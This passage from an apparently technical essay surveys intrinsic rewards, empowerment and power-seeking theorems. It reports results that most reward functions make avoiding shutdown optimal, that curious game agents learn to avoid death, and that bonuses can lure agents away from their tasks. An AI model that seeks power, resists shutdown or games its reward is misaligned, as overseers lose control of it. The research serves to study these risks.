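This differs slightly from Good's definition. If both boxes might be empty, and the agent discovers that they are, its prospects get worse and the part in brackets is negative. Good's measure averages over everything the agent might discover, so it is never negative.

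Lidayan and colleagues use the split to classify both intrinsic rewards and *reward shaping*, the more task-specific bonuses that designers add to guide an agent.

| What the bonus tells the agent | Examples |
|---|---|
| Information is worth more than it seems | Prediction error, visit counts, information gain, skill discovery, bonuses for varied actions |
| Information is worth more, and some states are worse, than they seem | Empowerment |
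| Information is worth more, and some states are better, than they seem | Bonuses for completing a necessary subtask for the first time |
| Some states are worse than they seem | Penalties for surprise, or for straining a robot's joints |
| Some states are better than they seem | Bonuses for being near a goal, or for having the ball |

A bonus misleads the agent when it stops being a good proxy for value. A penalty for surprise may help a driverless taxi avoid erratic drivers, but it could also make the taxi avoid Times Square because the advertisements there keep changing. Prediction error is a good proxy for value only if there is little randomness and most of what the agent can learn matters for its task. Information gain needs only the second condition, which fails when the agent can learn many irrelevant facts.

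### Bonuses that cannot displace the task

Designers can also write a bonus that doesn't change which behaviour is best, as Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds γφ(new state) − φ(old state) to the agent's reward at every step. In the discounted sum of these bonuses, the potential of each later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, both multiplied by the same power of γ. Everything cancels except −φ(starting state), which the agent can't affect, so the bonus changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

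Lidayan and colleagues allow φ to depend on the agent's whole history, so that it can measure how much the agent has learned. They prove that the best way of learning with the bonus is still the best way without it. They also prove that no other form of bonus can guarantee this, because for any other bonus there is an environment in which the agent maximises its combined reward by doing worse at the task.

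Suppose φ is 0.1 for each bit the agent has learned, and γ is 0.9. Reading the ten bits of facts raises φ from 0 to 1, so the agent gets 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. At every later step, it gets 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. Those penalties add up to −0.9 after discounting, so over an unlimited future the agent gains nothing from the bonus, and it goes back to inspecting the boxes. The cancellation depends on the agent looking far enough ahead. It also fails for the original bonus in the two-box example, which has no discounting and ends when the agent opens a box, before any penalties have offset the bonus.

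Lidayan and colleagues tested this on *meta-learning*, in which one program trains another to be a good learner. The agent had ten pulls on two levers, one of which gave a reward 10% of the time and the other 90%, and it didn't know which was which. Early in training, it switched between levers too much, so the researchers added a bonus based on how often it had pulled the first lever to give a reward. When they gave the agent this number directly as a bonus, it learned to stick with that lever even if it was the worse one. When they used the number as a potential, the agent improved faster than it did without a bonus and still reached the best strategy.

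Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a stronger condition, because the agent's policy depends only on its current state and learning continues from one episode to the next. Lidayan and colleagues prove that if φ never falls and has an upper limit, a policy that maximises the combined reward will eventually perform the task almost as well as the best possible policy. This is because φ must eventually almost stop rising, which leaves the agent with almost nothing to gain from the bonus.

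In one experiment, only one of an agent's 100 levers gave any reward. When the agent received a potential-based bonus, with the number of different levers tried so far as the potential, it tried more levers than it did without a bonus and still learned to pull the rewarding one every time. When it instead received a direct bonus for varied pulls, it kept switching away from the rewarding lever to collect the bonus.

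The researchers also used Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to get out. A direct bonus for being far from the bottom led the car to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using the car's current distance from the bottom as a potential worked no better than no bonus, possibly because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back. Using the furthest distance it had ever reached, slightly smoothed, helped it learn to reach the goal sooner. Lidayan and colleagues similarly rework the Intrinsic Curiosity Module's reward, basing it partly on the best accuracy the agent's predictions have reached so far, so that the agent can't keep earning reward by watching noise.

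These guarantees are limited. The theorem for ordinary reinforcement learning sets no time limit, so a bonus could distract an agent for a very long time before it does its task. If an agent can learn endless irrelevant facts, a potential that counts them has no upper limit, and the theorem doesn't apply. A potential can also preserve the best policy while encouraging the agent to learn useless things along the way. Still, an agent that maximises its return with such a bonus treats information much more like an instrumental goal, because it has no lasting reason to choose information over its task.

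### Maximising curiosity without getting the information

The problems described so far come from a bonus competing with a task. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) leaves out the task and shows that an agent that perfectly maximises an intrinsic reward still may not be good at acquiring information.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. When the machine starts, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. If it chooses inspection, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes blank. If it chooses play, the machine never reveals this, but the display keeps responding to button presses with random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule that produces them, so it learns nothing from them. It can hear the alarm in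 either mode.

Viteri and colleagues compare inspecting with playing, using a test based on Blackwell's. An agent that inspects could reproduce the kind of record it would have got by playing, since it can copy down when the alarm rang and invent the digits with coin flips. But it can't reproduce the answer from inspecting if it plays instead, because the alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent. Any method of guessing the answer will be wrong at least half the time in one of the possible cases.

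Inspection is therefore at least as good for any decision whose payoff depends only on the agent's choice and when, if ever, the alarm rings. That makes it useful for a wide range of goals, yet several standard rewards lead the agent to give it up:

- With a count-based novelty bonus, every best policy skips inspection if the agent collects the bonus for 64 steps or more, because the active display keeps producing a wider mix of observations.
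- With a reward for surprise, every best policy skips inspection at any discount factor below 1, because the display is always partly unpredictable.
- With empowerment as the reward, the agent also skips inspection, because its buttons control the display only in play mode.

Information gain does better, because an agent that maximises it inspects the machine at any discount factor below 1. Without discounting, however, the agent's total information gain over an infinite future is 2 bits whether it inspects the machine or only listens. An agent that only listens grows more confident during a long silence that the alarm will never ring, so its average uncertainty shrinks to zero even though it can never rule out a later alarm.

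How we measure a change in belief also matters. Suppose an agent can either learn four random bits all at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The first option provides 4 bits of information and the second provides 3, so a reward for information gain favours the first. A reward for the total amount by which the agent's probabilities move favours the second, because the agent updates its beliefs more often. The agent starts with 16 equally likely possibilities. Learning all four bits at once raises the probability of the true one by 15/16 and lowers the others by 15/16 in total, which earns a reward of 1.875. Learning a single bit moves the probabilities by a total of 1, so learning three in a row earns 3.

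Viteri and colleagues also prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability, a policy that is strictly more informative than another by their test always has a higher total information gain. The tie in the alarm example is possible only because the alarm could ring after any of infinitely many delays.

In the general case, one can construct a score that always increases when a policy becomes strictly more informative, but provably no algorithm can calculate such a score for every policy, even in some very simple settings. Limited versions of this score were also tested on 22 small planning problems, and one left smaller errors than a reward based on squared changes in belief on 18 of them, although an earlier benchmark had produced no wins.

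These results apply to agents that maximise their rewards exactly. A real agent that is still learning and tries some actions at random might inspect the machine anyway and keep what it learned.

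## Theorems on power and the definition of empowerment

Information is useful because it helps an agent choose between its options, and having more options is usually better. Researchers have two main measures of an agent's options. *Empowerment*, which Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005, is how much an agent can influence what it later observes. *POWER* is how well an agent could do from its current position, averaged over many possible goals. Designers have used empowerment as a reward, and theorists have used POWER to study whether most goals would lead an agent to keep its options open. Comparing the two shows how much the reward has in common with the convergent goal.

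### Empowerment as a channel capacity

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use a corkscrew to introduce the idea. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no wine to open, and they don't need to imagine their whole lives with and without it to decide this. Salge et al. propose empowerment as a similar shortcut, a number that an agent can calculate from its immediate surroundings, even without a task, to judge how well prepared it is.

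Let A be the agent's action and S its next sensor reading. H(S) is the uncertainty about the reading before we know the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. The difference is the information that the action carries to the sensors. Empowerment is the largest value this difference can take:

empowerment = max over p(a) of [ H(S) − H(S | A) ],

where p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. Engineers call this maximum the *capacity* of a channel, the most information that a noisy line can reliably carry. To look n steps ahead, we replace the single action with a sequence of n actions and use the sensor reading at the end. Since the maximum covers every way the agent could act, empowerment measures potential influence, and an agent can have a lot of it without using any.

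In a deterministic world, each action leads to exactly one sensor reading, so H(S | A) is zero and only H(S) is left. H(S) is greatest when all N reachable readings are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ N. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of sensor readings the agent can reach.

Klyubin and colleagues first illustrated this with a maze, in which an agent could move in four directions or stay where it was. Over five steps, the agent has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible action sequences. On an open floor these lead to only 61 different cells, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits. At the end of a long, narrow corridor it can reach only 6 cells, so its empowerment is about 2.6 bits.

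Noise reduces empowerment. A switch that always controls a lamp gives an agent 1 bit of empowerment, but if the lamp does the opposite a quarter of the time, the agent has only 0.19 bits. Ignorance reduces it too. If half of all switches have reversed wiring, an agent that can tell which kind it has gets 1 bit, while an agent that can't tell gets none, because the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whatever it does. An agent that can't see the lamp also has no empowerment, even if it controls the lamp perfectly.

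An agent that is switched off can't influence anything, so its empowerment is zero. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, which means that an agent maximising empowerment has a reason to stay alive without any separate reward for survival. It has less reason to explore, because if it already has high empowerment where it is, it has no need to learn about anywhere else.

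### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* turns its definition of power, the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, into a formula. Suppose we don't know which reward function R an agent will have, but we know how likely each one is. For each R, let V\*(s) be the highest return the agent could expect from state s. Then

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [ V\*(s) − R(s) ].

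We subtract R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent gets this reward no matter what it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total into an average per step, so the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

The theorems concern which actions are optimal for "most" reward functions. There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" is defined by comparing every way of shuffling a given assignment of rewards among the states. An action tends to be optimal if, whatever assignment we start with, it is optimal under at least as many of the shuffled versions as the alternative is.

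For example, suppose a door on the left leads to one room and a door on the right leads to a hall with two rooms. The agent will stay in whichever room it chooses, and only its long-run reward matters. Rewards of 5, 3 and 1 can be assigned to the three rooms in six ways. The left-hand room is worth 5 in two of them, so the agent should go left in two cases and right in four.

The proof uses the same kind of shuffling. If the rewards favour going left, swapping the left-hand room's reward with that of a room on the right makes them favour going right. Every assignment that favours the left can therefore be paired with one that favours the right, but some that favour the right remain unpaired because the right-hand side has an extra room. In general, the theorem requires that the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after the other.

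If the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Being switched off is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, while an agent that stays on can settle into many other states or cycles of states. The paper applies this to Pac-Man by keeping the rules of the game but changing what earns points. For most ways of awarding points, the player should still avoid being eaten immediately, because thousands of long-run outcomes are available only to a living player.

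These results hold when the environment has finitely many states and the agent can see the whole state and acts optimally. Real tasks rarely meet these conditions. The theorems also count every permutation of a reward function equally, while designers try to choose good reward functions. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) relaxes the optimality requirement and finds similar tendencies in a wide range of decision procedures.

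An agent doesn't always do best by seeking POWER. In one small environment from the paper, going north gives the agent more POWER than going north-east (3/4 compared with 2/3), because from there it can still reach everything worth reaching in the north-east and something else. But if rewards are random, north is the better choice only a third of the time and a detour the rest of the time.

POWER can also overstate what a real agent can do. Anyone could choose the winning lottery numbers, but it would be odd to say everyone has the power to win. The paper therefore includes a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows. By this measure, an agent can gain power just by learning. Suppose an environment has five possible end states, with random rewards between 0 and 1. An agent that knows nothing and acts at random gets an average reward of 1/2. It can get 3/4 once it knows how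 to reach three end states, and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an earlier model in 2015 that deals directly with resources. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, explains that their agent divides resources among the regions of a universe and cares more about the state of some regions than others. It will take resources from a region it doesn't care about if it can gain by using them elsewhere, and from a region it does care about if the gain elsewhere is large enough. Thorstad objects that designers would decide how much the agent cares about each region. If they gave a large weight to the region where people live, the same theorems would imply that the agent moves resources into it.

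### Comparing the two measures

Suppose an agent can reach 8 end states from one position, 2 from another, and only 1 from a third, where it has been switched off. Each end state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. There is no discounting, and the agent chooses the reachable end state with the highest reward.

The chance that N such rewards are all below x is x^N. The average highest reward is therefore the integral of 1 − x^N from 0 to 1, which is N/(N + 1).

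| Position | End states within reach | Empowerment | Average attainable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-way fork | 8 | 3 bits | 8/9, about 0.89 |
| Two-way fork | 2 | 1 bit | 2/3, about 0.67 |
| Switched off | 1 | 0 bits | 1/2 |

The measures rank the three positions in the same order. If the agent could go to any of the three, and no end state appeared twice, each of the 11 end states would be equally likely to be the best. The agent would then choose the eight-way fork with probability 8/11 and being switched off with probability 1/11.

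However, the measures differ in how much better they rate one position than another. Each doubling of the number of end states adds 1 bit of empowerment, but average attainable value cannot exceed 1. Going from 8 end states to 1,024 raises the agent's empowerment from 3 bits to 10, but raises its average attainable value only from 0.89 to just under 1.

This affects how much risk an agent should take. Suppose an agent at the eight-way fork will learn its goal only later. It can stay where it is or take a gamble that leads either to a fork with 1,024 end states or to being switched off. To maximise its average attainable value, it should take the gamble only if the chance of being switched off is below about 22%, but to maximise its expected empowerment, it should accept any chance below 70%.

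Being switched off has a value of 1/2 because "off" is treated as a state like any other, which some goals favour and others don't. If being off were worth nothing for any goal, the agent maximising its average attainable value would accept a risk of only about 11%.

### Where empowerment misjudges control

Turner describes several other cases in which empowerment gives odd results. The designer has to make an arbitrary choice about how many steps ahead to measure empowerment. POWER doesn't need a fixed horizon, because the discount factor determines how much weight future rewards get.

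Empowerment doesn't always converge as the horizon grows. Suppose an agent starts at a hub connected to four rooms and has to move at every step. After an odd number of steps it can be in any of the four rooms, so its empowerment is 2 bits. After an even number it is always back at the hub, so its empowerment is zero. POWER doesn't have this problem. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1] and the discount factor is close to 1, the agent keeps returning to the best room and earns an average reward of about 0.65 per step.

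Two agents can also have the same empowerment when one has more control. Suppose two travellers each stop in one of two towns for lunch and one of two cities for the night. The first traveller's choice of town determines the city, while the second can choose them separately. Each can reach two places after one step and two after two steps, so both have 1 bit of empowerment at either horizon. But the second traveller has four routes and the first has two. If each place has an independent random reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best route gives the second traveller a total of 1.33 on average and the first 1.23.

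Turner suggests fixing this by measuring the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to the whole sequence of states that follows, not just the last one. The second traveller would then have 2 bits of empowerment and the first 1 bit, and the agent at the hub would have 2 bits whether the number of steps was odd or even. But Turner considers POWER better suited to reinforcement learning, because it is based on the value an agent can obtain. The revised measure of empowerment only counts possible futures, so it would still grow by 1 bit each time their number doubled.

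### Ranking options without knowing the goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a more general result that doesn't depend on rewards that add up over time. In his model, an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes. The *lotteries* available to the agent at each point are the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about by some strategy. An agent has more power when this set of lotteries is larger.

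He then considers an agent that maximises expected utility but whose goals we know almost nothing about. Its utility function comes from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and allows every pattern of preferences except indifference between all outcomes. Whether this agent will choose the more powerful position depends on what we mean by a larger set.

| How the more powerful position compares with the other | How likely the agent is to choose it |
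|---|---|
| It offers all the same lotteries and more | More likely than the other |
| It extends the other's lotteries in every direction | Almost certain |
| It offers a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries and more | At least as likely as the other |
| It extends a relabelled copy in every direction | More likely than the other |

A position extends another in every direction if the agent can take any lottery available in the other and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. The agent can therefore do slightly better whatever it prefers. Extra money might have this effect for an agent with many possible uses for it. A relabelled copy is the same set of lotteries with the outcomes swapped. For example, choosing between tea and coffee is a relabelled copy of choosing between red and blue paint.

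A position that offers a relabelled copy of another position's options, plus extra ones, may not be more attractive. Suppose one position gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while another lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second position offers more choice, but only over how much probability to move from the first outcome to the second. The agent will want to move any only if it prefers the second outcome to the first, and the chance of that is 50%.

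Tarsney argues that several of Bostrom's categories are forms of power in this sense. An agent that survives could usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had died, and it has other options too. Free information never removes a lottery from the agent's options, which is closely related to Good's theorem. The argument for resources is weaker, since few resources help with every possible end.

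Most real choices remove some options and add others, which rules out the first two comparisons in the table. The two that use relabelled copies can still rank some of these choices, but many pairs of positions can't be ranked by any of the four. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can solve this problem without more knowledge of the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can choose between two kinds of control:

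- It can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely.
- It can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine with 1/12 each.

An agent that likes every outcome except one will rule out the outcome it dislikes, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that likes only one outcome will make that outcome more likely, which gives it an expected utility of 1/4 instead of 1/9. Which kind of control a random agent is more likely to choose depends on how common each type of agent is.

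Tarsney's results are more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that could gain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better than this for any utility function, and a position close to it is almost as good, so such an agent might take large risks to get there from a weak position. The results are much less useful in a world where many agents limit each other's power, because no agent can get close to absolute power and one that tries to gain more may lose other things it wants.

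### Gallow's objection and Tarsney's reply

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also imagines a superintelligent agent with random desires, Sia, but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each one. If nothing distinguishes the outcomes in advance, Sia is equally likely to prefer either action in a single choice between two.

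Gallow does find three biases. Sia tends to favour actions that leave less to chance, actions that preserve her desires, and actions that give her more choices later. The last bias agrees with the forks example. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require it.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. These may give Sia more choices in some situations, but not in all. If she wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would only delay the delivery. Having more options can also be a disadvantage, since choosing between them takes longer and other agents may resent her for having them.

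He separately objects to theorems about power. If we define power as the ability to achieve your ends with no downside, then power is useful by definition. Birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense if they come with no downside, but we shouldn't expect superintelligent machines to collect candles.

Tarsney replies that his own definition doesn't depend on what the agent wants, because it refers only to the lotteries the agent can bring about. He concedes that his proofs for the simplest comparisons are elementary, but says they have interesting consequences. If one position extends another in every direction, an agent will accept at least some small risk of a bad outcome to reach the first. The results also give some support to the claims about survival and information.

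This reply answers the charge that the results are true by definition, but it doesn't show that agents will usually find power worth the effort and risk of getting it. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Tarsney proves that an agent would accept some risk, but how much depends on its utility function.

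### How closely empowerment matches the goal

A reward for empowerment agrees with Tarsney's comparisons where they apply, provided that the agent can observe the final outcome and we count its strategies as its actions. If one position offers every lottery that another does, its empowerment can't be lower, because the maximum in the formula covers at least the same possibilities. Relabelling the outcomes doesn't change empowerment. The match is best at the extremes, where a switched-off agent has no empowerment and an agent with absolute power over N outcomes has log₂ N bits, the maximum possible.

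Between these extremes, empowerment ranks positions that Tarsney's comparisons leave unranked. In the example with ten outcomes, the ability to rule one out gives 0.15 bits of empowerment, and the ability to make one more likely gives 0.13 bits. An agent rewarded for empowerment would therefore choose the first ability, whereas an agent that wanted only one of the outcomes would do better with the second.

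POWER also ranks all positions, but we can change its ranking by changing the distribution of goals. In the earlier example, one robot can display any of 1,000 pictures and another can open any of four storerooms. If every picture and storeroom had a uniform random reward, POWER would also favour the pictures, by 1000/1001 to 4/5. We could correct this by assuming that few agents care which picture is on a screen. To correct a reward for empowerment, a designer would instead have to change what the robot can sense.

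The two also differ in what an agent does with its options. As Salge and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek out a desired goal state if its empowerment there would be low. An agent with one of the goals in the theorems goes to the eight-way fork because the fork leads to the best end state it can reach, and then it goes on to that state. An agent rewarded only for empowerment would stay at the fork as long as it could, because its empowerment would fall from 3 bits to zero as soon as it chose an end state.

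## Experiments with curiosity rewards

The theorems on information and power mostly describe agents that maximise their reward perfectly. A training experiment shows what one learning program does with one reward in one environment. Researchers can keep the program and environment the same, change the reward, and see how the behaviour changes. But the same reward can have a different effect with another program or environment, as curiosity rewards often have.

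Experiments with only a curiosity reward can also provide evidence about instrumental goals. If an agent rewarded only for novelty learns to dodge enemies, it has learned to do so as a means to novelty.

### Prediction-error curiosity

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, introduced the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which rewards an agent for failing to predict the results of its own actions. The simplest version would have the agent predict every pixel of the next image. But that would bring back the noisy-TV problem, because the agent could never fully predict something like leaves moving in a breeze. Pathak and colleagues wanted the reward to ignore anything that the agent cannot affect and that cannot affect the agent. At each step, their module works as follows:

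1. A neural network called the encoder compresses the image before the action and the image after it into 288 numbers each.
2. An *inverse model* uses both sets of numbers to guess which action the agent took. The encoder learns from the errors in these guesses, so it keeps details that reveal the action and has no reason to keep the leaves.
3. A *forward model* uses the first set of numbers and the action to predict the second set.
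4. The agent receives a reward proportional to the squared distance between the prediction and the actual numbers.
5. The forward model learns from its error, so a similar event usually earns less next time.

The researchers tested this in a version of the video game Doom, where the agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms and received a reward only for reaching it. When the agents started 270 steps away, the one without a curiosity reward never succeeded, while the curious agent learned to find the vest every time. From 350 steps away, the curious agent still succeeded in two-thirds of its training runs. Agents that received random numbers as a bonus never reached the vest, so the curiosity reward must have done more than make the agent's behaviour more varied. The curious agent also still succeeded when white noise covered 40% of the image, although a version that predicted pixels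 did much worse.

### Random network distillation

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a later method that measures how unfamiliar an image is without predicting what happens next. It uses two neural networks. The *target* network has fixed random weights, so it always turns a given image into the same arbitrary list of numbers. The *predictor* network learns to reproduce these lists for the images the agent has seen. Neural networks usually make larger errors on inputs unlike those they were trained on, so the predictor's error serves as the novelty bonus.

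The researchers checked this with handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of examples rose.

This approach removes one cause of the noisy-TV problem. No forward model can predict whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, but the target network has a fixed output for a picture of each side, and the predictor soon learns both outputs. An endless stream of new pictures could still distract the agent, as it can when the reward is based on visit counts.

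When a game ended, Burda and colleagues cut off the agent's expected return from points but let its expected return from curiosity continue into the next game. They reasoned that a player attempting a risky jump towards a secret room would otherwise treat losing as the end of all future discovery and become too cautious. In their setup, a curious agent that loses only has to spend time getting back to somewhere interesting.

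### Playing games without a score

By 2018, researchers had mostly used curiosity to supplement a task reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) removed the task reward and trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with a forward model's prediction error as the only reward. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal what the designer wants. In Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score.

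The researchers recorded game scores only to evaluate the agents. The curious agent scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games with an encoder like Pathak's, and in 70% with a random, unchanging encoder. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the game software broke down and began cycling through background colours.

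In Breakout, hitting more bricks leaves the remaining ones in a more complicated pattern, which makes the next events harder to predict. The curious agent therefore scored points as a by-product of looking for surprises. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, it did worse than random play.

These results suggest that seeking novelty helps with many goals, but the environments tested favour that conclusion. Burda and colleagues point out that game designers deliberately introduce new things as players make progress. Warehouses and power stations are not designed to offer more novelty as an agent makes progress.

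### The television in the maze

The same study tested the noisy-TV thought experiment. An agent had to cross a nine-room maze and was rewarded only for reaching the goal. It never found the goal without curiosity, but usually learned to reach it every time once curiosity was added. When the researchers added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, learning became drastically slower, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

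This result is consistent with the earlier test in which the curiosity module ignored white noise. The agent had no control over the noise, but it changed the channel itself. The module's encoder keeps whatever reveals the agent's actions, and a sudden new picture reveals that the agent has just pressed the button.

Lidayan and colleagues note that exploring a maze can be useful even when the agent finds nothing, because it can then focus its search on a smaller area. Changing channels on a TV doesn't narrow the search, but it still earns a prediction-error reward.

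An agent can also get stuck this way without a television. Burda and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared random network distillation with prediction error in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps, keys and treasure. Their version of the game sometimes randomly repeated the player's previous action. The agent rewarded for prediction error moved back and forth between two rooms, because near the boundary it couldn't predict whether its next step would take it across.

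### Avoiding death and seeking danger

Pathak's curious agent learned to kill or dodge enemies in Super Mario Bros., although it received no reward for doing so and no penalty for dying. Pathak and colleagues suggest that an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, which soon stops surprising it. In their study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues found agents avoiding death more widely. They explain that death returns the agent to the start of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well. In Breakout, losing the last life also restores the familiar wall of bricks.

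This is self-preservation as an instrumental goal, but how strongly the agent avoids death depends on how much novelty it would lose. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 earns 1 unit of curiosity reward per step at the edge of the territory it knows. If it dies, it must spend 100 steps getting back through familiar places that earn nothing. Its expected return is 100 if it survives and about 37 if it dies, so death lowers its expected return by 63. It should refuse an action with a 10% chance of death unless the action earns more than 6.3. If the reward at the edge falls to 0.1 per step, the agent should accept the same risk for anything above 0.63.

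Agents trained with random network distillation in Montezuma's Revenge received a novelty bonus as well as points from the game. Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began to interact with dangerous objects. Burda and colleagues saw it jump back and forth over a moving skull, move in between laser gates, and step on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that these situations remained novel because they were hard to reach and so were rare in the agent's past experience. In one episode they examined closely, the novelty bonus also rose sharply when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy and when it lost a life.

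A reward for novelty therefore produced self-preservation only where dying offered agents little that was new. The same kind of reward encouraged agents to take risks where danger was more novel than safety.

Death in these games differs from the shutdown that Omohundro had in mind, because the agent always starts again and keeps earning curiosity rewards. If death permanently ended the rewards, any agent that expected more positive ones would have some reason to survive, even if dying itself earned a large reward. The experiments are better evidence about how curious agents treat setbacks than about whether they would resist being switched off.

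### Where the bonuses did not help

Random network distillation was compared with other methods on six games in which points are hard to find. All the agents below received points from the game, and those in the middle two columns also received a bonus.

| Game | No bonus | Prediction error | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
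| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The novelty bonus made a large difference in the first three games and little in the others. In Montezuma's Revenge, the prediction-error bonus was worse than no bonus.

In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) suspected that better learning programs explained some of the progress that researchers had credited to bonuses. They added several bonuses, one at a time, to the same learning program, Rainbow, and trained each version on 200 million frames per game. For comparison, they used *epsilon-greedy*, a very simple exploration method in which the agent usually takes the action it rates best but occasionally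 picks one at random.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses clearly helped. An older bonus based on estimated visit counts reached about 5,000 points, matching the newer methods. But in five of the six hard games, the bonuses did no better than epsilon-greedy exploration, which scored much higher than they did in Gravitar. In games where points are easy to find, the visit-count bonus usually made the agent worse, while prediction error and random network distillation only matched epsilon-greedy. The researchers tuned every bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and left out some of the techniques that had accompanied random network distillation, so the bonuses might have done better with other settings. Still, the results suggest that a bonus that works in one game may not help in another.

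The effect of an intrinsic reward also depends on how the agent represents what it sees. Kayal and colleagues compared four intrinsic rewards in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where the agent has to find a rare reward. When the agent received a compact description of the grid, it explored best with a bonus for rarely visited states. When it received colour images, that bonus did much worse, mostly because the program had trouble learning which images were similar. Performance fell less with a reward for varied actions, though that reward wasn't always the best. A reward for distinguishable skills did not improve exploration, because skills can be easy to tell apart without covering much of the grid.

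### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Researchers have since tried curiosity rewards on language models that learn to reason. In the usual setup, a model writes several answers to a maths problem, a program checks the final results, and training makes the correct answers more likely. Early in training, the model often settles on a few ways of answering and stops trying others.

*CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) first tried a bonus for rare lines of reasoning. The method summarised each response as a list of numbers, sorted the lists into cells, and counted how many responses fell in each cell. Most responses fell in the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another. This resembles the problem with colour images in MiniGrid.

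They replaced the counts with a measure of how unlikely the model finds its own response. If a response contains T tokens (words or parts of words), the measure is

B = −(1/T) Σ log p(token),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token given the text before it. A model could easily raise this number by writing nonsense, so Dai and colleagues cap the bonus at a fraction of the reward for correctness. If a wrong answer scores −1 and the cap is a third of that, the most surprising wrong answer still scores about −0.67. Among correct answers, the unusual ones gain most. Among wrong answers, the confident ones lose most.

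This bonus raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on four maths benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6%. On one set of competition problems, the share the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. The bonus also preserved the difference between the model's confidence in its correct answers and in its wrong ones, which ordinary training had gradually erased.

Dai and colleagues also tested a second bonus with another training algorithm. It uses up to 16 predictors, each trained on a different sample of past answers, to estimate how well a partly written answer will score, and it rewards the model for writing answers on which their predictions differ. With 16 predictors, the average rose from 46.5% to 48.6%. This bonus is closer to a reward for seeking information, because the predictions differ most on the kinds of answers that were rarest in the training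 samples. The bonus for unlikely responses measures only how unusual an answer is for the model that wrote it, and the model learns from the checking program whether that answer was worth trying.

### Rewards for certainty

Intuitor, a method from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), rewards nearly the opposite. It trains a language model using only the model's own certainty as the reward, without any correct answers. The reward is zero if the model considers every possible next token equally likely, and it rises as the model concentrates its probability on a few.

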